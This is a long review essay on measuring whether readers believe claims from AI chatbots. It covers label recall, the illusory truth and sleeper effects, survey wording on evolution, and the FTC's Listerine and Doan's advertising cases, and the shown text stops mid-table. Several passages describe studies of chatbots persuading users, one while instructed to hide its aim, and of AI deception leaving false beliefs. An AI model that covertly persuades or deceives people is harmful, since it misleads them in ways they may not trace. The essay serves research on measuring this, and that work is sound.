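Labels might help people remember whether a source was an AI or a person. Since August 2026, chatbot providers in the European Union have had to tell users that they are dealing with an AI. Recent experiments suggest that people's memory for labels depends heavily on where they encounter them.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some participants saw an AI label on a card before the conversation and on a banner throughout it. Afterwards, 97.8% of them recalled the label, but 29.5% of the participants who had seen no label also recalled one. In every group, between 98% and 99% knew they had talked to an AI, so some people may have inferred that there was a label rather than remembered one. The same inference could account for some of the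 97.8%.

These answers concern a conversation that had just ended. Someone who knows she talked to an AI this morning might not remember next month whether a particular statistic came from that conversation or from a newspaper.

People who only read a text are much worse at remembering its source. *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source* (König, Podszun and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 774 German adults read a short text about nutrition. About half of them saw a note directly below it saying that ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, had written the text. They all then rated the text and drafted a message about it to a friend. When the researchers asked whether the text had mentioned who wrote it, only 41.5% of the 383 people who had seen the note said yes, and only 135 (35%) named ChatGPT or an AI. Nobody in the group without the note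 did, so the note did inform some readers.

Participants with more education and more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to identify the source. König and colleagues suggest that readers may have concentrated on the content because they expected questions about it, as Metzger and colleagues' participants may have done. Participants may also have paid little attention to the survey overall, although all passed two attention checks.

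The messages to friends show that people can easily leave out the source of a claim when they repeat it. Of the 569 people who wrote a message, 17 mentioned AI. About half of the 569 had presumably seen the note, so at most around 6% of those who saw it mentioned AI. A friend who believed a message that didn't mention AI would not have known that the claim came from one.

Labels on pictures may have even less effect. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) had 2,870 UK adults read a news article with either a press photograph or a closely matched AI-generated image, then asked them whether the image was AI-generated. Of those who saw the AI image, 51.6% said yes if it had a label and 45.8% if it had none. But 47.2% of those who saw the real photograph without a credit also said yes.

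Participants had to answer yes or no, so many were probably guessing, and the question was about the image's origin, not the caption. Even so, they had spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average, and about half of those shown a plain label below the image gave the wrong answer. People who thought the image was AI-generated were also less interested in the outlet's newsletter, even if they had seen the real photograph. Distrust of the outlet may have made some of them suspicious of its pictures.

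### Remembering the label and believing the claim

A reader who remembers the label may still believe the text. König and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between readers who noticed the AI note and those who missed it, though readers who noticed it were somewhat less willing to share the information. The texts were accurate, so readers had no particular reason to distrust them.

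In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the chatbot moved opinions by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale with the label and 12.6 without it. They also told a third group what the chatbot would argue for, how it would argue and that it had instructions to hide its aim. Opinions in that group moved by only 6.3 points. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) likewise reports that messages were about equally persuasive whether participants thought an AI or a human expert had written them.

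The same seems to hold for at least some misleading content. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports that a misleading article about trickle-down economics influenced readers whether the researchers attributed it to a person or an AI. Participants in the experiment with AI-edited pictures, described in *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), formed more false memories even though every edited picture had a label. Since nobody saw the edited pictures without labels, the experiment can't show whether the labels reduced the effect.

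### Belief that outlasts memory of its source

Ines believes that the water failed its test but has forgotten where she got the idea. She will say "yes" if a researcher asks whether the water failed, but will probably say "no" or guess if asked whether the assistant said so. Using the attribution question to count deceived readers would leave her out and include Owen, who remembers the claim but doesn't believe it. Such mistakes can also distort the totals for a whole group.

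Metzger and colleagues and Zindulka and colleagues measured how well people remember sources, not whether they still believe false claims after forgetting the source. The case for readers like Ines is therefore indirect but fairly strong. As Tanyas and colleagues would expect, Metzger and colleagues' participants remembered many statements whose sources they had forgotten. Some of the political influence that Hackenburg and colleagues measured lasted for months, and some people who kept such an opinion probably could no longer trace it to one conversation.

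Forgetting a source might even create a belief, since some readers doubt a claim only because a chatbot made it. In what psychologists call the "sleeper effect", a message from a distrusted source becomes more persuasive over time as people stop connecting the two. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes an experiment in which participants waited 45 minutes before the test because the researchers expected the link between a claim and its source's credibility to have faded by then. If the same happens with chatbots, Owen could reject the assistant's claim today and believe it next month, once he remembers only that the water failed.

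Laboratory experiments can easily hide this problem. When participants read about a topic from only one AI system, anyone who recognizes a claim can work out that the AI made it. Outside the laboratory, people get information about the same topic from chatbots, search summaries, news sites and friends, which is closer to Metzger and colleagues' six websites. Attribution questions will probably work less well there than a simple experiment suggests.

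A reader who has forgotten the source is also harder to correct. If the company behind the assistant announces that the assistant gave wrong answers about local water supplies, Marta can apply the warning to what she was told. Ines may not connect the announcement to her own belief, especially if she thinks she read about the test in the newspaper or formed the belief from the taste of the water.

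## Trivia experiments: when a remembered statement seems true

People tend to judge a statement truer if they have come across it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Owen, who rejects the assistant's claim about the tap water, may therefore still find it a little more plausible than if he had never read it.

### Repeated statements

An early survey by Allport and Lepkin found that people were more likely to believe rumors they had already heard. According to *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, Hasher and colleagues were the first to produce this effect in an experiment, which used trivia. In the standard design, participants read a mix of true and false statements. Later they rate how true a second set of statements is, some new and some repeated from the first.

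TED, a public database of truth-effect experiments, holds data from 56 studies with 12,002 participants. For studies that allowed only "true" or "false" answers, the database's statistical model implies that a typical participant would call a typical statement true about 50% of the time if it was new and about 65% of the time if they had read it before. Where participants used a rating scale, repetition raised their ratings by about 8% of the scale. The effect varies a lot between people, and the model implies that roughly one person in five shows no effect or the opposite one. The database includes only studies with openly available data, and its average effect of 0.70 standard deviations is larger than the roughly 0.50 in an earlier meta-analysis.

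Knowledge only partly protects people from believing a false statement because they have seen it before. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) reports three studies in which some participants read lists where only 30% of the statements were true. These participants judged false statements about things most people didn't know to be true 32% to 39% of the time if the statements were new and 42% to 44% of the time if they had seen them before. For false statements about things people generally did know, the figures were 15% to 19% and 21% to 25%.

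Researchers can cause the effect by testing people twice. This may have contributed to the control group's extra false answers on the second robbery test.

### Recollecting the source or finding the statement familiar

In most of these experiments, participants have no reason to trust or distrust a statement. Begg, Anas and Farinacci (1992), however, in *Dissociation of Processes in Belief*, ran four experiments in which statements came from sources described as truthful or untruthful. A participant who remembers that an untruthful source made a statement should reject it. If she has forgotten the source, the statement may only seem familiar, and she may take that as a sign that it is true.

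With a truthful source, recollection and familiarity both favor the answer "true". With an untruthful source they conflict, and the conflict makes it possible to estimate each one separately. Let R be the probability that a participant recollects the source, and F the probability that she calls the statement true because of its familiarity when she doesn't recollect the source. The probability of a "true" answer is then:

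- R + (1 − R) × F for a statement from a truthful source
- (1 − R) × F for a statement from an untruthful source

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives R. Dividing the second by 1 − R gives F.

The table shows how this works with hypothetical figures. F stays at 0.65, and participants call new statements true half of the time.

| Recollect the source (R) | "True", truthful source | "True", untruthful source | "True", new statement |
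|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 79% | 39% | 50% |
| 20% | 72% | 52% | 50% |
| 0% | 65% | 65% | 50% |

Begg and colleagues found that participants rated statements from untruthful sources as truer than new ones, unless the sources were especially memorable. This is the difference between the lower two rows of the table and the top one. When the researchers impaired participants' control over their judgments, recollection had less influence, but familiarity had as much as before.

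These ratings are fairly good evidence of belief. A participant who only reported what she had learned in the experiment would call the untruthful sources' statements false, so wanting to give the expected answer would reduce the effect. The beliefs are probably weak, though, since few people care much about trivia, and a little familiarity may be enough to change a guess.

### Recognizing a statement and judging it true

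Familiarity may mislead people who have forgotten where a statement came from, but Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2025), in *On the relationship between recognition judgments and truth judgments*, found that a clear memory did not protect people and had nearly the reverse effect. In three experiments, they compared participants' judgments of whether a statement was true with their judgments of whether it was old or new. Because someone who answers "old" may be certain that she has read the statement or may be guessing, the researchers used a statistical model to separate these two states.

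Participants rated statements as truer when they judged them to be old, and the difference was larger when they were in a state of certainty than when they were unsure. Nadarevic and Erdfelder found the same result when they used how certain participants felt instead of the model. In all three experiments, whether participants thought a statement was old affected its judged truth more than whether they had really seen it.

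The two sets of findings are compatible because remembering a statement is different from remembering a reason to reject it. Begg and colleagues' participants had such a reason whenever they remembered that a statement came from an untruthful source. Someone who is certain she read about a failed water test, but remembers nothing else, has no reason to doubt it. Readers of AI-written text may often be in that position, since Metzger and colleagues found that participants remembered statements well but had almost no memory of whether an AI had written them. Metzger and colleagues adapted some of their trivia from Nadarevic and Erdfelder's truth-effect research but did not ask participants whether the statements were true.

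Some of the link between recognition and truth ratings may arise because a statement that sounds right can also seem familiar, leading participants to say they have read it before. This would help explain why judging a statement "old" predicted truth ratings better than actual repetition did. It also means that a correlation between recalling an AI's claim and believing it doesn't prove that the recall produced the belief.

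Judging whether a claim is true while first reading it seems to keep it from seeming truer later. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) showed people statements about products, of which either 20% or 60% were advertising. Participants who had only read the statements later rated them truer than new ones. Participants who had judged the truth of each statement as they read it rated old and new statements about equally true. The share of advertising made no difference to either result.

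### Pravda after four weeks

The sleeper effect, in which a distrusted source's message becomes more persuasive over time, concerns longer periods and whole arguments. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave history students at Yale a booklet of four short articles on disputed questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Each article ended with the name of its source. Some students saw the submarine article credited to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% had rated trustworthy in an earlier survey, and others saw it credited to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had rated trustworthy.

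The main analysis used the 61 students who completed the first survey, read the articles and took an unannounced test four weeks later. Each student read two articles from trusted sources and two from distrusted ones, making 122 cases of each kind. In the table, net change is the share of cases in which a student had moved toward the article's position since the first survey, minus the share in which the student had moved away.

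| | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions correct, right after reading | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| Factual questions correct, four weeks later | 64.5% | 66.7% |
| Net change of opinion, right after reading | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| Net change of opinion, four weeks later | 12.3% | 14.0% |

Students learned the content equally well from trusted and distrusted sources but at first accepted much less of it from the distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss described this attitude as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it", which is Owen's position. Four weeks later, the distrusted sources had about as much influence as the trusted ones.

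An earlier explanation was that people forget who said something sooner than they forget what was said. Hovland and Weiss did find that students who did not already share an article's view were the worst at remembering a distrusted source. But 55% of these students could still name the source after four weeks, and the few who had adopted the article's view were not clearly worse at this than the rest. They therefore suggested that people can remember a source when asked and still not think of it when the topic comes up.

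The rise for distrusted sources was a net 9 cases out of 122. Hovland and Weiss tested whether opinion changed differently for the two kinds of source over the four weeks, and more than half of that difference came from the decline for trusted sources. They had no group that read nothing, so we can't tell how much opinions would have changed without the reading.

### How well the sleeper effect has held up

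Many later researchers failed to find a real increase in persuasion. In a relative sleeper effect, a message from a distrusted source loses less influence over time than the same message from a trusted one. In an absolute sleeper effect, people become more persuaded over time, by more than any drift in a group that never saw the message. Only an absolute effect would lead people who at first rejected a claim to accept it.

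Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, looked for the sleeper effect in 17 experiments containing 29 separate tests. Five tests gave a significant effect, but the team could not reproduce several of those results. The most convincing result came from a close repetition of an earlier successful study, with a six-week delay. Persuasion rose when participants read the message before learning it was unreliable, but not when they learned this first. Pratkanis and colleagues proposed that the message and the warning have opposite effects of about equal strength, and that the warning's effect fades faster.

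*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 sets of results. Over time, people who had a reason to distrust the message moved 0.08 standard deviations toward its position, but so did people who had seen no message. Those with a trusted source became less persuaded by about 0.2 standard deviations. On average, then, the sleeper effect was only relative, meaning that persuasion held up better among people who had a reason to distrust the message than among those with a trusted source.

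Persuasion rose in absolute terms under narrower conditions. It increased by about 0.25 standard deviations, significantly more than in the groups without a message, when the reason for distrust came after the message and people had the knowledge, interest or repeated exposure to think the message through. The rise was also larger when the reason for distrust had at first canceled most of the message's influence. The effect is small, and nearly nine in ten data sets came from university students, but it rests on much more evidence than the original experiment.

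Kumkale and Albarracín also found that people who had just read a distrusted message agreed with it more than people who had not read it, by 0.19 standard deviations. Readers who say they don't believe a chatbot may therefore already have moved a little toward its claim.

### When to ask readers what they believe

A reader who rejects an AI's claim today probably won't usually accept it a month later, though some readers may. In delayed retests after AI persuasion, the average effect shrank. But the average can shrink even if some people come to believe the claim later, and an immediate test would have counted those people as not deceived.

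A sleeper effect can occur only if something first reduces a message's influence. Knowing that a text comes from an AI often doesn't reduce it. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the AI label made no difference to persuasion, so there was no lost influence to recover. A fuller disclosure of the chatbot's aims did halve its influence, but participants read it before the conversation, and sleeper effects have seldom appeared when people learn the reasons for distrust before the message. The effect is more likely in readers who find an answer convincing and learn afterwards that it came from an unreliable system.

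The trivia experiments give little guidance about what happens over weeks. In three-quarters of the test sessions in TED, participants judged the statements on the day they first read them, usually within minutes. Results on longer delays conflict. Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2014), in *Initial judgment task and delay of the final validity-rating task*, found no truth effect after ten minutes in one common design and concluded that both the delay and the first task matter. *Is it all about the feeling?* reports a larger effect after ten minutes than after a week. Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, still describe the role of the delay as insufficiently understood.

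Researchers measuring delayed belief would do best to test a different group of people at each point in time, each group with its own control group. Hovland and Weiss recommended separate tests for their own design. The results of Bell and colleagues add a reason to do so. A participant who has to decide today whether the water failed its test may be less influenced by the claim's familiarity next month than an ordinary reader would be.

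The wording of the later question also matters, because mentioning the assistant reminds Owen of his reason for doubt. In a follow-up to the Yale experiment, Kelman and Hovland reminded some participants of the distrusted source just before the delayed test. Kumkale and Albarracín calculated that persuasion fell by 0.21 standard deviations among those participants and rose by 0.11 among those who weren't reminded. Neither change was statistically significant, but both were in the direction Hovland and Weiss had predicted. A question that leaves out the assistant is closer to Owen's situation when he stands at the tap.

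Corrections reach people after the message, and that order favors a sleeper effect. In an experiment by Gruder and colleagues, participants read a persuasive message and then a note saying that its conclusion was wrong. With a plain note, persuasion later rose by 0.05 or 0.23 standard deviations, depending on the wording, and neither rise was statistically significant. When the note also contained statements meant to provoke resistance to the message, the rises were 0.39 and 0.44, and both were significant. Participants in AI deception studies usually get a similar correction at the end, when the researcher explains that the chatbot's claims were false. Some may later remember a claim without thinking of the explanation, so it would be worth asking them again a few weeks later whether they believe it.

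## A survey question on evolution, with and without "according to"

Naming the source of a claim in a question can change the answers a great deal. In surveys of what American adults know about science, putting "According to the theory of evolution" in front of a statement raised the share of people who called it true by at least 24 percentage points.

### The question and its critics

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) sponsors the surveys, and its oversight body, the National Science Board, publishes the results in *Science and Engineering Indicators*. Most questions are short statements that people judge true or false, such as "Electrons are smaller than atoms." Nine questions make up a knowledge score. The surveys have also long included the statement "Human beings, as we know them today, developed from earlier species of animals." According to the National Science Board's *Correct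 answers to individual factual knowledge questions* (2020), between 42% and 53% of respondents correctly called it true in each survey from 1985 to 2018.

Americans do about as badly on some other questions. In 2018, 49% answered the evolution question correctly, but only 44% knew that lasers don't work by focusing sound waves. The evolution result stood out in comparison with other countries. The National Science Board's *Science and Technology*, a chapter of the 2006 *Indicators*, reports that 44% answered correctly in the United States, 70% in Europe and China, and 78% in Japan, although American adults seemed to know slightly more science than others overall. Americans also did worse than people in most other countries on "The universe began with a huge explosion."

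Many of those who answered "false" may have known what the theory says. The statement is about the world, so it works as a belief question, but the survey used it to test knowledge. A biology student who can explain common ancestry but thinks that God created humans separately would answer "false", and the survey would count that as a gap in the student's knowledge.

The Board left both questions out of the 2010 *Indicators*. *What happened to evolution at the NSB?*, from the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), a group that defends the teaching of evolution, describes the dispute that followed. Louis Lanzerotti, who chaired the responsible committee, said that the answers "conflated knowledge and beliefs". Jon Miller, who devised the evolution question, disagreed. He asked how anyone could call a person scientifically literate if that person says the earth is at the center of the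 universe, even while knowing that scientists think otherwise. The Board later called the omission a mistake, according to NCSE's *Evolution in Science and Engineering Indicators 2014*. It discussed the questions again from 2012 but still leaves them out of the knowledge score.

Miller has a point, because philosophers usually hold that nobody can know something without believing it. On that view, a person who can only report what biologists think knows a fact about biologists rather than about evolution. But that is probably enough if the survey is meant to find out whether schools have taught people the theory.

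### The same statement with a preface

To see how much the wording mattered, researchers randomly assigned people to judge either the original statements or the same statements with "According to the theory of evolution" or "According to astronomers" in front. The table shows the percentage who answered "true". The 2004 figures come from the 2006 *Indicators*, and the later figures come from the National Science Board's 2018 edition.

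| Statement and year | Original | With preface | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evolution, 2004 | 44% | 74% | 30 points |
| Human evolution, 2012 | 48% | 72% | 24 points |
| Big Bang, 2004 | 35% | 62% | 27 points |
| Big Bang, 2012 | 39% | 60% | 21 points |
| Big Bang, 2016 | 39% | 69% | 30 points |

The Board later revised the 2004 figures for the original wording to 42% and 33%, which makes the differences slightly larger.

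In 2012, 1,152 of the 2,256 respondents got the original evolution statement. The survey assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have been about equally religious and equally well educated. A 24-point difference between groups of that size is far too large to be due to chance.

The "according to" preface changes the question from what respondents believe to what they think the theory says. Suppose that everyone who accepts human evolution also knows that the theory of evolution includes it. Then, of every 100 Americans in 2012, about 48 accepted the statement, 24 attributed it to the theory without accepting it, and 28 did neither. The 24 are like Owen, who can report what the assistant said about the tap water but doesn't believe it.

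But they don't necessarily all reject evolution. The survey counts "don't know" as incorrect, so some may have been unsure whether the statement was true. Others may have known nothing about the theory and guessed the answer from the preface.

### Asking about elephants

Another way to keep religious views out of the answers is to ask about a species other than humans. When the National Science Foundation planned wording experiments, experts in the sociology of religion advised that evangelical and fundamentalist Christians are more likely to reject evolution in humans than in other species. So the researchers tried the statement "Elephants, as we know them today, descended from earlier species of animals." In the 2016 survey, 74% called it true, compared with 52% for the statement about humans.

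The elephant statement mentions no theory or scientists, so it is still a belief question. Many people who would not say that humans developed from earlier animals apparently think that elephants did. Their answers about humans are therefore weak evidence of whether they understand the general idea that species change.

In Science News Explores' *U.S. grasp of science is improving*, Peter Muhlberger, an analyst at the NSF's statistics center, called the new version an improvement on the old question and said the team was considering leaving humans out of the wording in future surveys. But a rise in correct answers doesn't show that the new wording measures knowledge better, because the question may have become easier.

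### Which wording measures knowledge best?

The National Science Board's *Testing Alternative Wording of the Big Bang and Evolution Questions* (2018) describes a check on whether each wording measures knowledge of science. If it does, people who answer correctly should also do well on the nine questions in the knowledge score. For each wording, the Board therefore compared the average score of people who answered correctly with that of people who didn't. The table shows the difference on the nine-point scale.

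| Topic | Original | With "According to" | Without humans or an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.0 (elephants) |
| Big Bang | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 (expanding universe) |

The last Big Bang version was "The universe has been expanding ever since it began", which 64% called true in 2016. On both topics, answers to the version with the preface were most closely related to the rest of the score, and the Board concluded that this version was the better indicator of factual knowledge. The version of the evolution question about elephants did no better than the one about humans.

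The preface probably did not produce a larger difference just by making the question so easy that only people who knew very little got it wrong. The elephant statement was about as easy as the prefaced evolution statement, with 74% correct against 72%, but its difference in scores was only 1.0.

The Board also warned that a new wording may contain cues, such as the mention of scientists, that lead people to the right answer for reasons other than knowledge. A respondent who has never heard of the Big Bang could reason that a survey probably wouldn't mention astronomers unless they had said something like it. If everyone used this cue equally, the prefaced question would probably have become a worse measure of knowledge, so the 1.7 is some evidence against that. But the check can't rule out that people who are good at tests, and who would also tend to do well on the other nine questions, are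 better at spotting cues.

The check also did not include the separate measure of acceptance of evolution that the NSF had planned. The NSF reasoned that a good knowledge question should be closely related to knowledge and only weakly related to acceptance. The Board compared responses with general science knowledge, and its results on understanding of the scientific process were less clear.

### Does the original question measure identity?

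Dan Kahan, a Yale professor of law and psychology, argued in *Climate Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* that, among the general public, the original evolution question measures whether religion plays a large part in a person's cultural identity, not how well that person comprehends science.

Kahan gave about 2,000 Americans an 18-item test of scientific knowledge and reasoning. On a good test item, people with higher overall scores are more likely to be right, but this was barely true of the evolution item. The chance of answering "true" was fairly close to 50% both for people who scored somewhat below average overall and for people who scored somewhat above.

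That flat average combined two very different groups. Among people with average test scores, the less religious had about an 80% chance of answering "true" and the more religious about 30%. The chance rose with test scores for the less religious, as it should, but fell slightly for the more religious. Even religious people in about the top 2% on the test, who could usually solve a very hard probability problem, had only about a 25% chance of answering "true". Because the comparison is between people with equal scores, the gap can't be explained by religious people knowing less science overall.

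With the preface, the difference between the two groups disappeared, and in both groups people with higher test scores were more likely to answer correctly. In Kahan's figures, published by the Cultural Cognition Project, 55% answered the original question correctly and 81% answered the prefaced version correctly. Kahan found the prefaced version too easy to be very useful, since nearly everyone with even middling science comprehension got it right.

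This is strong evidence that the original question is a poor test of religious respondents' knowledge, but weaker evidence that their answers express identity rather than belief. Someone who sincerely thinks that God created humans in their present form would answer "false" to the original statement and "true" to the prefaced one, and so would someone who answers "false" to the original out of loyalty to a church.

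According to the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan also found that religious people with higher science scores were more likely to say that humans developed over millions of years but "God guided this process" when a question offered that option. They were less likely to say that God had created humans within the last 10,000 years or so. Some religious people who answer "false" to the original statement may therefore accept that humans evolved but object to a version of evolution that leaves out God. If so, the true-or-false question mismeasures their beliefs as well as their knowledge.

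The best reply to Kahan, *No Missing Link*, disputes a broader claim, that believing in evolution is unrelated to understanding it. It notes that earlier studies had mostly tested students or used tests unsuited to the general public. In a 2016 survey of 1,100 Americans, its researchers asked 17 questions about topics such as inheritance and natural selection, all worded to ask what scientists think. People who attributed the origin of plants and animals entirely to natural processes scored 15.2 out of 26 on average, while creationists scored 11.8. Knowledge still predicted acceptance after the researchers accounted for religion, politics, age, gender and education.

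That makes a complete separation of knowledge and belief implausible, but the study asked about plants and animals, not humans, and the link was weaker among more religious people. People who thought God had guided evolution throughout scored 12.3, not significantly higher than creationists, and the main analysis combined the two groups. Knowledge therefore did little to distinguish people who deny that species developed from people who think God directed the process.

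The survey also couldn't show whether learning about evolution leads people to accept it or accepting it leads them to learn more. Arold has better evidence, from US states that changed how much their science standards covered evolution. Arold compared students who were in school just before and just after a change, and found that more coverage increased their knowledge of evolution and their belief in it as adults, but did not reduce their religiosity.

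Neither result makes the original question a good test of knowledge. *No Missing Link* itself relied on phrases like "according to scientists" so that people who reject evolution could show what they know about it. Knowing a theory can lead people to believe it, but researchers still have to measure knowledge and belief separately.

### From "according to astronomers" to "according to the assistant"

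A researcher studying the tap-water claim could borrow the split test. Half the readers would judge "The town's tap water failed a safety test last year", and the other half the same statement with "According to the assistant" in front. A large difference between the halves would show that many readers distinguish what the assistant said from what is true.

The preface helped the science survey measure knowledge of what scientists think by keeping people's own beliefs out of the answers. But a deception study has to measure belief rather than recall. The prefaced question is unsuitable for that, because Owen answers "true" to it as readily as Marta, who believes the claim.

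Without the preface, the question may not measure belief either. Many Americans have firm views on where humans came from, and those views affected their answers even on a test meant to measure knowledge. Few people have such views on last year's water test, but some readers, like Owen, may still take the plain question to be about the assistant's answer. Kahan's problem could return with a politically charged claim, such as a false story about a candidate, because some readers might answer according to which side they support.

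Subtracting one percentage from the other is also riskier with an assistant. In the survey, the difference is a rough count of people who know the theory but don't accept it, because few people accept human evolution without knowing that the theory includes it. But many readers may believe an AI's claim after forgetting that the AI made it, as Ines does. Suppose that of 100 readers, 30 are like Marta, 30 like Owen, 20 like Ines and 20 like Karl, who neither recalls nor believes the claim. If they all take the questions literally and nobody guesses, the prefaced statement would get 60 "true" answers and the plain one 50. The difference is 10, but 30 readers recall the claim without believing it.

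The Board's warning about cues applies more strongly here. A reader who remembers nothing could guess from "According to the assistant" that the assistant had said something about a failed test. If the same person then gets the plain question, the preface has already reminded them of the claim and of any reason to doubt it. Giving each version to a different group avoids the reminder, but the researcher can't tell which individuals recall the claim without believing it.

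The validity check is probably the most useful thing to borrow. The Board judged its wordings by how well they predicted other signs of knowledge, and a deception researcher could judge question wordings by how well they predict other signs of belief. If answering "true" to the plain question strongly predicts choosing bottled water, and answering "true" to the prefaced question predicts it less well, the plain question is probably measuring belief. If both predict it equally well, many readers may be treating them as the same question.

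## Listerine and Doan's: what the advertisements said and what buyers believed

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order a company to stop making a false advertising claim. It can also make the company publish a correction, but only if buyers came to believe the claim and will probably go on believing it. The remedy can therefore depend on what buyers believe as well as on what the advertisement said. Survey evidence about buyers' beliefs was important in two such cases, about Listerine mouthwash and Doan's back-pain pills.

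### Conveying a claim and leaving a belief behind

To find an advertisement deceptive, the FTC has to show that the advertisement conveyed a claim, that the claim was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what people buy. *Opinion of the Commission* (Anthony, 1999), the FTC's decision in the back-pain case, explains that the FTC doesn't have to prove intent or show that any particular buyer was misled. It is enough that a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers would be misled, so an advertisement can be legally deceptive without having deceived anyone.

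Researchers can test what an advertisement conveys by showing it to people and asking what it said or implied. This is an attribution question, which people can answer correctly without believing the claim.

To order corrective advertising, the FTC must also show that the advertisement played a substantial role in creating or reinforcing a false belief, and that the belief will linger after the advertisement stops. People like Owen don't count as evidence for this.

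### Listerine and colds

Listerine went on sale in 1879, and from 1921 its makers told the public directly that it helped with colds. The FTC issued a complaint in 1972 and concluded that the claim was false. Viruses cause colds, and the mouthwash can't reach the sites of infection in a useful concentration. In 1975 the FTC ordered the manufacturer, Warner-Lambert, to include a correction in its next ten million dollars' worth of Listerine advertising, about a year's budget. The company appealed, and *Warner-Lambert Company, Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent* (Wright, 1977) gives the appeals court's reasons for upholding most of the order.

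The most important evidence came from the company's own market research. From 1963 to 1971, Warner-Lambert commissioned the Product Q surveys of housewives on a national panel. The FTC's *Warner-Lambert Co* (1975) gives the wording and results of two of the questions, in the findings of the administrative law judge who first heard the case.

| What people said | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
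| "Effective for colds and sore throats" was a main idea of recent Listerine advertising | People who had seen or heard a lot of it | About 70% |
| The same, in July to September | The same | 64% |
| Listerine is "one of the best" mouthwashes against colds and sore throats | Everyone surveyed | 43% in late 1963, about 59% from 1968 |

The recall question was about what the advertising said, and the rating was about what the mouthwash does. Subtracting about 60% from 70% wouldn't give the share of people who knew the claim but didn't believe it, because different groups answered the two questions and some people may have believed in Listerine without remembering its advertising.

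The recall figure also includes some false recall. In a 1968 survey, 76% of people who recalled a lot of advertising said that Listerine's advertisements made the colds claim, but 26% said the same about Micrin, a rival mouthwash. According to the judge, no competitor made such a claim. Some people probably picked the claim from the list because it sounded like something a mouthwash company would say.

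Wright used the ratings as evidence that the public held a false belief, and the summer recall figure as evidence that the claim's influence lasted. The company ran its colds advertisements in the colder half of the year, yet after about six months without them, recall had fallen only to 64%. This is weak evidence of lasting belief, because people can remember a slogan for years without accepting it. The ratings Wright had were better evidence, because nearly as many people rated Listerine "one of the best" in the months without colds advertisements as in the months with them.

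Even that doesn't show what would happen if the advertisements never came back. To predict this, the court relied on two marketing experts. One expected belief to stay at about 60% for two years and still be high after five, and the other expected it to fall by no more than 5% a year. The company offered no evidence against either forecast. The first expert also testified that a belief lasts much longer than the memory of the advertisements that created it. If so, a drop in recall wouldn't have shown that belief was fading.

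It was harder to establish whether the advertising had caused the belief. The judge compared Listerine with Scope, its closest competitor, which only about 7% of people rated as highly for colds in 1968. The comparison rules out a general faith in mouthwash as the explanation, but not other differences between the brands, such as the claims on Listerine's label. The judge also reasoned that the belief must have come largely from advertising because Listerine doesn't work against colds. This doesn't quite follow, since colds clear up by themselves and people who gargle may credit the mouthwash. Still, after fifty years of advertising, with no rival making the same claim, the advertisements very likely played a substantial role.

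Wright thought so too, and remarked that otherwise "companies everywhere may be wasting their massive advertising budgets". The opinion suggests that in some cases the FTC might presume that an advertisement has created a lasting belief. Judge Robb, who dissented on the correction, objected that the majority's test would cover almost any advertisement that the FTC had ordered a company to stop. A presumption would make this worse, because the FTC could then use evidence of what an advertisement conveyed in place of evidence of what people believed.

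The court removed the opening words "Contrary to prior advertising" from the correction because the order already ensured that people would notice the correction. The remaining text read, "Listerine will not help prevent colds or sore throats or lessen their severity." Time's *Corrective ads for Listerine* reported that the Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

### What the Doan's advertisements conveyed

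Doan's pills had been on the market for most of a century when the drug company Ciba-Geigy bought the brand in 1987. The company's market research found that people thought Doan's was weaker than the leading painkillers. From 1988 to 1996, the company spent about $65 million on advertisements that showed Doan's beside brands such as Advil, Tylenol and Bayer and said it had an ingredient the others lacked. This was literally true, but no study had shown that the ingredient, magnesium salicylate, relieved pain any better. The FTC issued a complaint in 1996 and later found that the advertisements implied Doan's worked better for back pain than other painkillers. By then the brand belonged to Novartis, Ciba-Geigy's successor.

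Both sides had tests of the advertisements, with very different results.

| Test | When people answered | Reported a claim of superiority |
|---|---|---|
| Ciba-Geigy's tests in shopping malls | Soon after seeing an advertisement | About 30% to 45% |
| A mall test for the FTC's lawyers | Soon after seeing a television advertisement | 57% |
| Ciba-Geigy's telephone tests | One or three days later | At most 8% |

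Novartis relied on the telephone tests. Anthony replied that the legal issue was whether the advertisements made the claim, not whether people remembered it days later. The interviewers had also asked only open questions about what the advertisements stated, so they were likely to miss any claim the advertisements only implied.

The mall tests are good evidence on whether the advertisements were deceptive. But their questions were about what the advertisements said, so they don't show what people believed about Doan's.

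### Asking buyers without showing them the advertisement

To measure belief, the FTC's lawyers commissioned a mail survey by the research firm NFO in December 1996, about six months after the last advertisement. Without first seeing any advertising, people with back pain said how much they agreed that a given brand was "more effective than other over-the-counter pain relievers for back pain". Marketing experts for both sides agreed that this was the right method, because people who have just watched a commercial may describe the commercial instead of their own opinion. The FTC disregarded one of Novartis's surveys for this reason.

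*Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle Concurring in Part and Dissenting in Part* (1999) gives the results for all six brands in the survey. Swindle agreed that the advertisements were deceptive but opposed the correction.

| Brand | Users who thought it superior | Non-users who knew the brand and thought it superior |
|---|---|---|
| Doan's | 78.9% | 44.6% |
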